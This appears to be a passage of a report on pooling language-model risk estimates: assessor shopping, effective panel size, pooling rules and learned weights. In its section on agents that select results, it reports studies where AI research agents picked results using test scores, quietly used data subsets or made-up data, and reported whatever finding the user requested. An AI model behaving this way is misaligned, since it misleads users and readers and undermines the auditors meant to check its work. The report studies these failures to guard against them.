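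Rules often set a threshold. Suppose a regulator lets the developer release its system only if the estimated risk is below 2%. With answers centred on 5% and a spread of 0.8, one assessor chosen blind would give an estimate below 2% about 12% of the time. If the developer could try 20 independent assessors, at least one would give an estimate that low about 92% of the time. A sponsor with a threshold to meet is in much the same position as a researcher who needs a significant result.

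A labelling study combines hundreds or thousands of labels, so their random errors partly cancel. This doesn't happen with a single risk estimate unless someone repeats the run and averages the results, so a sponsor can also select a favourable random draw.

The most effective remedy in text labelling is mostly unavailable for rare harms. A researcher can pay people to label 100 tweets and treat their labels as nearly correct, but nobody can supply 100 correct answers about the chance of a serious AI incident. Human experts can give estimates, which may also be wrong. For most risk questions, an outsider can therefore measure how far a published figure is from the answers of other defensible assessors, but not how far it is from the truth.

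A set of models and prompts can still contain the answer a sponsor wants, even when each one is reasonable. Schoenegger and colleagues' tests of forecasting prompts also suggest this.

### AI agents that select results themselves

A sponsor can also hand the whole analysis to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps, and the agent may then do some of the selecting. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning project from first idea to finished paper. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data.

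In machine learning, a researcher trains a model on one portion of the data, uses a second to make choices, and keeps a third, the test data, for a final check. Using test scores to choose which result to report spoils that check. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their scores on the first two portions. They then swapped the test scores so that the best-ranked candidate had the worst test score and the worst-ranked had the best, and let each system choose again.

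After the swap, the share of trials in which Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the system chose the bottom-ranked candidate in 49.0% of trials, having never chosen it before. Nobody had asked either system for flattering results. In both systems, the step that scores candidates had access to the test results.

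The evidence on other choices was mixed. Luo and colleagues asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets on which to test its method. When the instructions gave the best earlier score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when they did not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets listed, whatever their difficulty. Luo and colleagues also offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and found no sign that either system picked the more flattering one. Order again influenced Agent Laboratory, which reported only one particular measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed that measure first. Both systems sometimes used a subset of the data or made up new data without disclosing it in the paper. A result can therefore depend on arbitrary choices that neither the user nor the reader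 knows about.

The same study tested whether an auditor could spot these faults. A Gemini model judged projects, half of which contained a given fault, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The model was right 51.4% of the time with only the finished paper and 74.0% with the code and the logs of every step. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. A published risk estimate with one prompt and one answer gives an auditor about as little to work with as the paper alone. Luo and colleagues had to insert some of the faults by hand. A sponsor could also hide its failed attempts by leaving them out of the logs.

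An agent can also pursue a result because the user asks for it. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported a small but highly significant association in the requested direction (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

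The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. In the same units, the first agent's estimate was −0.0045 points on a depression scale, which falls within the second agent's margin of error of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect so small an effect, but a reader who saw only its conclusion would still get the opposite impression. This is one pair of runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

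More recent coding agents also seem to respond to what the user hopes to find. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post summarising research on such agents, describes an experiment in which wording that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. According to the post, the agents kept the same statistical analysis but changed which results they reported. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution.

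Language models sometimes refuse to help with misconduct, but a refusal may be only partial. In *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a Scientific American article about chatbots and academic fraud, the research-integrity specialist Elisabeth Bik says that even models that do not write a fake paper outright may offer suggestions that help the user produce one. Refusals offer even less protection against shopping among risk estimates, because each of the developer's 20 requests is an ordinary question about a probability. The misconduct is discarding 19 of the answers, which the developer can do without any model's help.

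### Shopping without meaning to

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to report it under pressure. Deliberately shopping for an assessor is a failure of integrity. Baumann and colleagues measured accidental errors, which involve no such failure. Someone picks a combination that happens to mislead, without choosing it for its result. Such an error is as likely to hurt a sponsor as to help it, unless the models themselves err in one direction.

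Much selection in practice probably comes from honest analysts whose expectations guide their choices. Suppose an employee of the developer believes from experience that the risk is 2% or 3%. The first assessor's estimate is 9%. She notices that the prompt has no request for base rates, adds one and gets 6%. She then asks for arguments on both sides, gets 3% and stops, because the answer now looks reasonable. She could defend each change, and she never set out to find a low number.

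Suppose the sponsor accepts the first answer below 4%. Under the same bell curve, with a centre of 5% and a spread of 0.8 in log-odds, each attempt has a 39% chance of success, so she needs 2.6 attempts on average. The expected log-odds of the answer she accepts are 0.79 below the centre, which corresponds to 2.3%. The shift is about half what a dishonest sponsor gets by searching 20 independent assessors, and she needs only about an eighth as many attempts.

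A sponsor can distort the result by revising the prompt just once. If she accepts any answer below 5%, but revises the prompt after a higher one and accepts the next answer whatever it is, the expected figure is 3.7%. This can happen even if the revision does not itself push answers down, because she looks for faults only when the answer is high.

The direction of the distortion depends on what the analyst expects. Someone who thought the risk was 15% would stop at high answers and publish a high figure. In either case, the estimate partly repeats what the analyst already believed, although readers will take it for the model's own judgement. A plausibility check by a human expert, such as the one in SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, can catch real mistakes. But if someone replaces the values the expert finds implausible with new answers from the model, the final set will lean towards what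 the expert expected.

A sponsor that deliberately shops for an answer knows how many it has thrown away. The employee in the example may not think of her first two prompts as attempts, because each seemed like a mistake she then corrected. If asked how she reached 3%, she could describe the final prompt in good faith and never mention the 9%.

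## Does pooling several models give a better forecast, and how independent are they?

A panel that counts every answer stops the sponsor from discarding the ones it dislikes. But it would still be a poor choice if the pooled estimate were less accurate than one good assessor's answer. Researchers have tested the accuracy of pooling by asking groups of language models to forecast real events and scoring the pooled forecasts once the outcomes were known.

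The average or median of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, an effect known as the "wisdom of the crowd". Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, looked for the same effect in language models. They took 31 yes-or-no questions from a three-month tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Within 48 hours of each question opening, they put it to 12 models, three times each, with the same prompt. They then compared the models' median answer with the median human forecast from the tournament, which had 925 human participants.

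The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The human median scored 0.19, but the difference from the models could easily be chance (p = 0.85).

With only 31 questions, this does not show that the two crowds were equally good. Judging by the spread of the scores, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.08 in either direction, so the models could have been much better or much worse than the humans. Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which treated any difference below 0.081 as negligible. That is a loose standard, as they acknowledge. Answering 50% to every question would have scored only 0.06 worse than the human crowd, which is within the range the test treated as negligible.

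The models' median did better than a typical member but worse than the best one, GPT-4. The 12 models' scores averaged 0.23, and GPT-4 scored 0.15 (lower is better). GPT-4 would have been hard to pick with confidence beforehand, because in an earlier tournament it had not done significantly better than forecasting 50% on every question. Even afterwards, 31 questions were too few to separate the models statistically, apart from one that did very badly.

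The models also tended to overestimate how likely the events were. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Taking the median could not correct this because most of the models erred in the same direction.

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted that the small number of questions had limited what the 12-model study could show. They set up a much larger test, *ForecastBench*, which releases 1,000 questions every two weeks about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. In the first results, superforecasters (people with a long record of accurate forecasts) clearly beat the best language model. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a ForecastBench baseline that pools nine forecasts per question, from three models with three prompts each. It has the same design as the eligible set in the invented example, on a smaller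 scale.

### Pooling repeated runs of one system

The simplest way to pool forecasts is to run one system several times. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which copies of a language model search the news independently and each give a probability. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182, the mean of ten runs 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, five pooled runs scored much better than one, and 15 scored only slightly better than five.

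Returns diminish this early because repeats reduce only the random part of the error, and five runs already remove 80% of its variance.

Averaging ten runs of this system lowered the score by only about 4%, so most of the error remained. Alur and colleagues also found that the forecast probabilities were too close to 50%. Averaging could not have corrected this, since the runs shared the same bias. Moving the averages away from 50% with a fixed formula lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging ten runs had given.

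### Why an average beats its average member

There is an exact relationship between a group's error and the errors of its members. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take it from earlier work on neural networks. Let pᵢ be the forecast of member i, p̄ the mean of all the forecasts, and y the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

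group error = average member error − spread

Each member's error is (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y). When we square this and average over the members, the cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The average squared member error therefore equals the spread plus the squared group error.

Suppose three assessors answer 10%, 20% and 60%, for a mean of 30%, and the event does not happen. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.137. Subtracting the spread of their answers (the variance), 0.047, gives the squared error of the mean, 0.09. If the event does happen, the assessors' average squared error is 0.537, the spread is still 0.047 and the squared error of the mean is 0.49.

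The spread cannot be negative, so the mean never scores worse than its members do on average. It can still score worse than the best member. If the event does not happen, for example, the assessor who said 10% scores better than the mean. The identity holds for the mean of the probabilities under squared error, and the median has no such guarantee.

A more varied panel can be less accurate. If the third assessor in the example gives 90% instead of 60%, the spread rises from 0.047 to 0.127. But if the event does not happen, the average member error rises by more than the spread does, and the group's error goes up from 0.09 to 0.16. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against reading the identity as a causal claim, because nobody can change the spread while holding the members' errors fixed. He cites forecasting data in which a wider spread went with larger group errors.

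### When the models know too little

Pooling did badly in Douven's own experiment. He asked 15 models, from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6, to judge statements taken from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Each model answered once, with the same prompt, which told it not to search the internet. His main test used 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, by which time every model's training data had ended.

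He tried the mean, the median and two methods trained on 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025. One was logistic regression, which gives each model a weight. The other was a neural network, which can also learn more complicated combinations.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
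| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |

Both the mean and the median did worse than a forecast of 50% on every question. The mean was on the right side of 50% for only 51% of the questions, about as often as a coin toss would be. The models evidently had little useful information about these events but gave confident forecasts, and pooling the forecasts did not supply the missing information.

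The ban on searching probably explains much of this. Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search on 64 markets still open at the time of the forecast. It scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, while the market prices scored 0.1111. Search made a far larger difference than the number of runs did in their other tests. This suggests that the evidence packet may affect a fixed panel's accuracy more than the panel's size does.

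The learned weights helped, though less than they appear to in the table. Logistic regression only just beat 50%, and it was closer than the mean on 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them. Douven also found a formula that used only two models, subtracting Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converting the difference into a new probability. It scored 0.243, but it can only produce answers between 27% and 73%, so part of its success must come from avoiding confident mistakes.

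Douven attributes the gain from learned weights to differences in the models' errors. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy had almost no relation to weight. That fits the theory, but a correlation of this size is weak evidence with only 15 models. Nine models received negative weights, so the pooled estimate fell when one of them gave a higher probability.

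For rare harms, a panel could seldom learn such weights at all, because it would need many comparable questions with known outcomes.

### When the models already know the answer

Tests on past events can make a model look like a better forecaster than it is. If the model's training data includes reports of an outcome, which researchers call contamination, the model may be repeating what was reported instead of forecasting it.

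Douven measured the effect of contamination by comparing questions that resolved before and after each model's training data ended. Every model with enough earlier questions got a larger share of them right, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On an initial set of 208 questions, many of them open to contamination, the mean forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the ten large ones. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%.

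The ranking of individual models changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from fourteenth to sixth. Douven says that ninety-four questions are too few for a stable ranking, so some of this movement is noise. Still, choosing panel members by their scores on old questions might reward memory. Contamination also changes which errors the models share, so a measurement of their independence on old questions may not hold for new ones.

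Search can also leak information from after the cutoff. A researcher who tests a system on a past event can tell the search engine to return only older articles, but publishers update pages without changing the date. Alur and colleagues checked 502 search records by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results revealed something from after the cutoff. They then recalculated the system's score, assuming it had no skill on any question with five or more suspicious results. The score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks do not explain their results.

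Training data cannot contain the outcome of an event that has not yet happened, so contamination affects the evidence for pooling more than it would affect a panel's answer to a real risk question.

### Pooling two models or more

The largest comparison, by Peng and colleagues, avoids most of the contamination problem because it uses forecasts that ForecastBench collected before the outcomes were known. They selected 70 forecasters, or assessors in the sense used so far, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information. The forecasters had not all answered the same questions, so Peng and colleagues formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 forecasters, each with at least 1,000 questions that all its members had answered.

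In each group they set aside the most accurate forecaster and formed every pair of the weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all. They used half of the questions to learn a weight for each forecaster in a pair and the other half to test the result. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's score.

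These figures describe the best pair in each group, which Peng and colleagues chose using the test results. Groups had about 70 pairs on average, so luck will have helped the best one. They also chose the strongest forecaster by its test score, so it may have been lucky too, which would have made it harder to beat. Across all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest forecaster when their forecasts were combined with learned weights, but only 6% did with a simple average.

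Someone fixing a panel in advance doesn't know which forecaster will turn out strongest, so it is fairer to compare a pair with its own two members. The simple average was at least as accurate as both members in 66% of pairs, and a combination using learned weights was in 96%. The weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also correct a tendency of both members to answer too high or too low. The 96% may be slightly too high, because closely related questions could appear in both the half used to learn the weights and the half used to test them.

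Larger pools did not reliably do better. With learned weights, at least one two-member pool of weaker forecasters matched the strongest forecaster in 11 groups. The count was 12 for three-member pools and 11 for both four- and five-member pools. But these counts again reflect only the best pool of each size. A panel fixed in advance will usually be closer to a typical pool, for which extra members also make the result depend less on which forecasters it includes.

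### How many independent assessors is a panel worth?

The benefit of extra members depends on how far they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each assessor's error has variance s² and that the errors of any two assessors have correlation r. The sum of n errors contains n variances of size s² and n(n − 1) covariances of size r × s². Dividing by n², as with repeated runs, gives

variance of the average error = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

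If the assessors were independent, an average of m of them would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective panel size*, the number of independent assessors that would average out error as well as the actual panel does:

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten assessors with a correlation of 0.6 have an effective size of 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6.

| Assessors on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
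|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The panel's effective size never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between assessors, no matter how many assessors it has. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred assessors are worth hardly more than ten. Ten assessors with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than twice as much as a hundred with a correlation of 0.6.

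Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that a similar limit applies when models classify statements as true or false. In their model, an assessor's errors depend partly on a difficulty that all assessors share and partly on chance. If each assessor is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, their formula gives an error rate of about 14% even with unlimited assessors combined optimally. With independent errors, the rate would approach zero. They also prove that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models, so choosing a weaker model over a more accurate one can help only when errors are correlated.

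The 0.6 correlation is only an illustration, and the true value is hard to measure. Dividing the average member's squared error by the group's gives a rough estimate of the effective size. On Douven's 208 questions, the 15 models' scores averaged 0.342 and their mean forecast scored 0.266, which gives an effective size of 1.3. For Alur and colleagues' ten runs of one system, it is 1.04.

Both figures are too pessimistic, because Brier scores measure the distance to an outcome of 0 or 1 instead of to the true probability. If two perfect forecasters both say 50% for a coin toss, both are wrong by the same amount every time. Their errors look perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake. The relevant error for a risk estimate is its distance to the true probability, which nobody can observe for a single event.

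### Members that make different mistakes

A panel designer can still look for models that are about equally accurate but disagree with one another. Aitchison and colleagues, at the London forecasting company Mantic, tested how much this helps. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b further trained on forecasting questions. All five received the same research material for each question, so differences between their forecasts did not come from different evidence.

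They considered pools of five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and scored all 101 possible combinations. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They then removed each model in turn and looked for the best combination without it.

Removing Grok 4 lowered the pooled score the most, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. The drop was about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi gave similar forecasts, so one could largely replace another, while Grok's forecasts differed more from theirs.

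The differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They consider the order of the models solid and the exact sizes of the differences indicative. Even the order is somewhat uncertain, because they used the same 113 questions to choose the best division and to measure the loss from each removal. There may also be a commercial interest, since the company builds forecasting systems and the model with the largest share was specially trained.

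In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a different kind of task. They had three models use photographs to estimate people's weight, the mass of small objects and the price of products. On the first two tasks, they also ran each model 15 times at each of five temperatures. Taking the median across the three models at a temperature of zero worked best overall, and the extra variety from higher temperatures did not help significantly. In one example, two of the models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimates, whereas running one of those models repeatedly would only have reproduced its error.

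These results support using models from several developers instead of running one model many times. Models from different developers may still err in the same direction, though, and Aitchison and colleagues' results suggest that several leading models give much the same answers.

### Shared error and the sponsor's room for manoeuvre

A low effective size harms accuracy much more than it harms the panel's protection against shopping. The invented example shows why. Its assessors' answers had a variance of 0.64 in log-odds around their common centre. If the centre itself is off by an unknown amount, and this shared error has a variance of 0.96, then the correlation between two assessors' errors is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.64), or 0.6, provided their individual deviations are independent.

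Averaging ten assessors cuts the individual part from 0.64 to 0.064 and leaves the shared part at 0.96. The total falls from 1.6 to 1.024, about the reduction expected from an effective size of 1.6. If the pooled estimate is 5%, the typical range is 3.9% to 6.3% based on the individual part alone, and 1.9% to 12.6% with the shared error included. A reader who saw ten assessors agree closely could easily mistake the narrower range for the panel's real precision.

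A sponsor that picks one assessor can exploit only the error specific to each assessor, because the shared error is the same whichever one it picks. Pooling ten assessors removes nine tenths of the variance from these individual errors, provided nobody chose the assessors for their answers.

The direction of the shared error is hard to predict. The 12 models in the 2024 study leaned towards yes, and Alur and colleagues' system, which could search, stayed too close to 50%. Either tendency would make the estimate for a rare harm too high. Douven's models had no search and were far too confident. In SaferAI's cyberattack study, the language model's estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts'. A correction that improves forecasts on one set of questions could worsen them on another.

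Most of the scored questions also differ from those in a risk assessment. Alur and colleagues collected the markets for their live test between 15 and 21 August 2025 and scored the 64 that had closed by 26 August. The 12-model study covered a three-month tournament, and Aitchison and colleagues' questions resolved between May and July 2025. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but the longest-range ones have yet to resolve. The events were also often far from rare; for example, 44 of Douven's 94 statements turned out to be true.

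Finding recent news and judging how it will develop over a few weeks helps in answering questions of this kind. Estimating the chance that an AI system causes a serious incident depends more on judging how people will misuse it and how well untested safeguards will hold. Models that learned from the same public discussion of those subjects could easily share mistaken assumptions.

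## Which pooling rule should the panel use?

The pooling rule matters little when a panel's members roughly agree, but it can change the result severalfold when their answers differ by orders of magnitude. For example, five assessors might put the chance of a serious incident at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. In the table below, p₁ to pₙ are the n answers and L is the log-odds of an answer. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts log-odds back into a probability.

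| Rule | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 5.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest answers and average the rest | 2.0% |
| Median | Take the middle answer, or the average of the middle two if n is even | 1% |
| Log-odds mean | Average the L values and convert back | 0.66% |
| Extremised log-odds mean | Average the L values, multiply by a number d above 1 and convert back | 0.017% if d = 1.73 |
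| Learned weights | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights fitted to past questions | Depends on the weights |

A sponsor who chooses between the arithmetic mean, the median and the log-odds mean after seeing the answers can report an estimate as low as 0.66% or as high as 5.2%, an eightfold difference. Less common rules widen the range further. Peng and colleagues and Douven also tested the harmonic mean, which is the number of answers divided by the sum of their reciprocals and gives 0.045% here.

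These five answers are deliberately far apart. Their log-odds have a standard deviation of 3.1, compared with 0.8 for the developer's 20 assessors in the earlier example. With a spread of 0.8 around 5%, the median and the log-odds mean both centre on 5% and the arithmetic mean centres on about 6.4%, so the sponsor gains little by switching among these three rules. Extremising, however, changes the pooled estimate even when all the assessors agree. With d = 1.73, it turns five answers of 5% into a pooled estimate of 0.6%.

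### When each rule makes sense

The arithmetic mean suits a panel whose answers reflect rival views. If exactly one of the five assessors is right and there is no reason to favor any of them, the probability of an incident is the average of their answers, 5.2%. The highest answers largely determine this average, with the single answer of 20% contributing four of the 5.2 percentage points.

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that averaging different forecasts produces a miscalibrated forecast even if each one is calibrated. The average is also not sharp enough, because it stays too close to the event's usual frequency.

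Suppose that incidents happen 1% of the time. Two assessors each look for a different warning sign, and each sign multiplies the odds of an incident by five. An assessor that sees only its own sign is right to answer 4.8%. If both see their signs and the signs are independent, the odds go up 25-fold and the true probability is 20%. But the average, median and log-odds mean of the two answers are all still 4.8%, because each assessor has only half of the evidence and none of these rules adds the halves together.

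Extremising is meant to correct for this by moving the pooled estimate closer to 0 or 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) justifies it on the grounds that forecasters have partly independent information, as in the example, and that the probability scale stops at 0 and 1, which compresses forecasts towards the middle.

The first justification is weak for a panel that gives every assessor the same evidence packet. If both assessors in the example had read the same single warning sign, 4.8% would be the right answer, and extremising would move the pooled estimate away from it. The second may apply, since Alur and colleagues found that their language models hedged towards 50%.

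For rare harms, the usual formula can also push in the wrong direction. Multiplying the log-odds by d moves any figure below 50% towards zero. Applied to the two assessors who both said 4.8%, it gives 0.56%, when the truth is 20%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that an average is too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of such events, so the correction should move it away from the base rate. If b is the log-odds of the base rate, then

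corrected log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

The usual formula is the special case with a base rate of 50%, where b is zero. In the five-answer example, a base rate of 0.1% raises the log-odds mean from 0.66% to 2.6%, while a base rate of 5% lowers it to 0.15%. A new kind of harm has no agreed base rate, so a sponsor could largely determine the pooled estimate by choosing the base rate.

Extremising does not always help, even in theory. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) studies forecasters with overlapping information and finds that extremising is more likely than not to be the right correction, but may not improve the result. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises extremising as an ad hoc fix for an average based on the wrong model of how people forecast.

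The log-odds mean fits a simpler situation, in which all the assessors have the same evidence and each misreads it by a random amount that is as likely to raise their log-odds as to lower them. Averaging the log-odds then cancels the errors. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a pooling formula from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. Its only parameter sets how far to extremise the result, and they argued that having just one makes the formula hard to overfit. The weakness of the log-odds mean is that it is very sensitive to answers near zero. In the five-answer example, changing the lowest answer from 0.01% to 0.0001% cuts the pooled estimate from 0.66% to 0.27%, although both answers mean "almost impossible".

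The median and the trimmed mean protect against isolated mistakes, such as a model reporting 0.20% as 20. Trimming can also improve calibration. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes dropping the outermost forecasts because the linear pool becomes more underconfident as forecasters disagree more.

### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

Accuracy tests show no clear winner among the rules that need no training. When Alur and colleagues pooled ten runs, the trimmed mean scored almost the same as the mean and the median. In Douven's experiment, the mean did better than the median, which did better than the log-odds mean.

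The results probably differ because of the members' confidence. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, because disagreement pulls the average towards the middle. That would have helped Douven's overconfident models, whereas Alur and colleagues' overcautious system gained from extremising. To choose between these rules for a rare harm, a panel's designer would need to know whether its members are overconfident or overcautious about it, and there is usually no record to show which.

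The Brier score barely separates one small probability from another, so it would hardly reveal a mistake. Most of the benefit Alur and colleagues found from extremising came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Their results therefore offer little support for extremising an estimate of 1%.

### Does the median resist manipulation?

If the assessor that gave 20% had given 90%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 5.2% to 19%, but the median would still be 1%. This is the usual argument for using the median when someone may try to manipulate the result.

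But the median depends heavily on which assessors are on the panel. Suppose the sponsor replaces the 20% assessor with a second one whose estimate is 0.01%. The estimates are now 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The median falls tenfold to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean falls by a factor of about four, from 5.2% to 1.2%. The table shows this swap and two cruder manipulations.

| Rule | Original panel | 20% replaced by 0.01% | 20% replaced by 0% | 0.01% replaced by 100% |
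|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 25% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.0% | 0.37% | 0.37% | 8.7% |
| Median | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Log-odds mean | 0.66% | 0.14% | 0% | 100% |

The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the last row follows Peng and colleagues' convention. Under it, a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the pooled estimate unless another member gives the opposite extreme.

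The tenfold fall reflects the wide gap between the middle answer and the one below it. If five answers were spaced around 5% as is typical for a spread of 0.8, replacing the highest with a copy of the lowest would lower the median to about 3.4% and the log-odds mean to about 3.5%, so the two rules would offer about the same protection.

Statisticians measure robustness by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the values that someone must control to push the result as far as they like. It is about half for the median, or three answers out of five, but only one value out of n for the mean of quantities that can take any size. Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how far one false answer can move their arithmetic mean. In a panel of five, a false answer of 100% raises the mean to at least 20%, while a false answer of 0% still leaves it at a fifth of the sum of the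 other four. The arithmetic mean is therefore easy to inflate and hard to deflate, which matters if the sponsor is a developer who wants a low figure.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the median stays within the range of the untouched answers while they are in the majority, and that range is wide when the panel disagrees widely. If the sponsor replaces the 5% and 20% assessors with ones that give 0.01%, the median falls from 1% to 0.01%, even though the sponsor controls only two of the five members, too few to reach the breakdown point.

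The breakdown point also comes from a theory about contaminated data, in which some values are errors and the rest are sound. But every assessor in the eligible set is defensible, including those that give estimates of 0.01%, so a critic who inspected the altered panel would find no corrupt answer to remove.

The median's insensitivity is also a drawback for safety. If two of the five assessors identify a real route to disaster that the other three miss, the median is the same whether their estimates are slightly higher than the others or much higher. The arithmetic mean would rise with their estimates, but it would rise just as much if they were mistaken.

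### Weights learned from past questions

The rules so far treat all members alike, whereas weights fitted to past questions favour some over others. An analyst can apply the weights to the probabilities, as in the first table, or to the log-odds, which gives

pooled log-odds = w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ

Learning the weights usually improves accuracy when there is enough data. On the same 1,121 pairs of forecasters, Peng and colleagues found that learned weights on the probabilities beat the simple mean in 85% of cases, and learned weights on the log-odds beat the plain log-odds mean in 77%.

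But the results depend on which of the two formulas the analyst fits, and an analyst could have defended either one beforehand. In one group, Peng and colleagues tried both on the same 28 pairs with the same training questions. With weights on the probabilities, 27 pairs matched or beat the group's strongest forecaster, compared with only two with weights on the log-odds.

The analyst must also decide whether weights can be negative and whether they must add up to one. Peng and colleagues ruled out negative weights, while Douven allowed them. Peng and colleagues also let the total vary, which can shift every estimate. Their fitted log-odds weights were 0.40 and 0.36 for one pair and 1.08 and 0.49 for another. If both members of a pair answered 1%, the first set of weights would give 2.9% and the second 0.07%. Peng and colleagues fitted the two sets to different models and questions, and neither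 set was meant for rare harms. Still, the fortyfold gap shows how much a learned rule can change an answer even when the members agree.

The choice of training questions matters too. Alur and colleagues fitted a correction similar to extremising, first on questions from the benchmark they were scoring and then on a different set. The first fit improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1071, and the second improved it to 0.1104, about half as much. Their fixed formula, which needs no fitting, did almost as well as the first fit. Its factor of √3 (the 1.73 used above) comes from earlier theoretical work. Douven trained his weights on questions whose outcomes some of the models may already have seen, and he leaves open whether different training data would have given similar weights.

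Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy for the linear pool faces the same difficulty. They transform the average with a two-parameter curve that leaves it unchanged if both parameters equal 1. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that an analyst has to estimate these parameters from training data, which weather services collect every day.

Past questions about rare harms provide almost no data for fitting weights. Suppose a panel had 160 past questions, as many as Douven used for training, about incidents that each had a 1% chance of happening. There would be a one-in-five chance that none of them happened, in which case the most accurate weights on the probabilities would all be zero and the rule would give 0% for every future question. One or two incidents would prevent this, but the weights would then depend almost entirely on which assessors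 happened to give high answers for those incidents.

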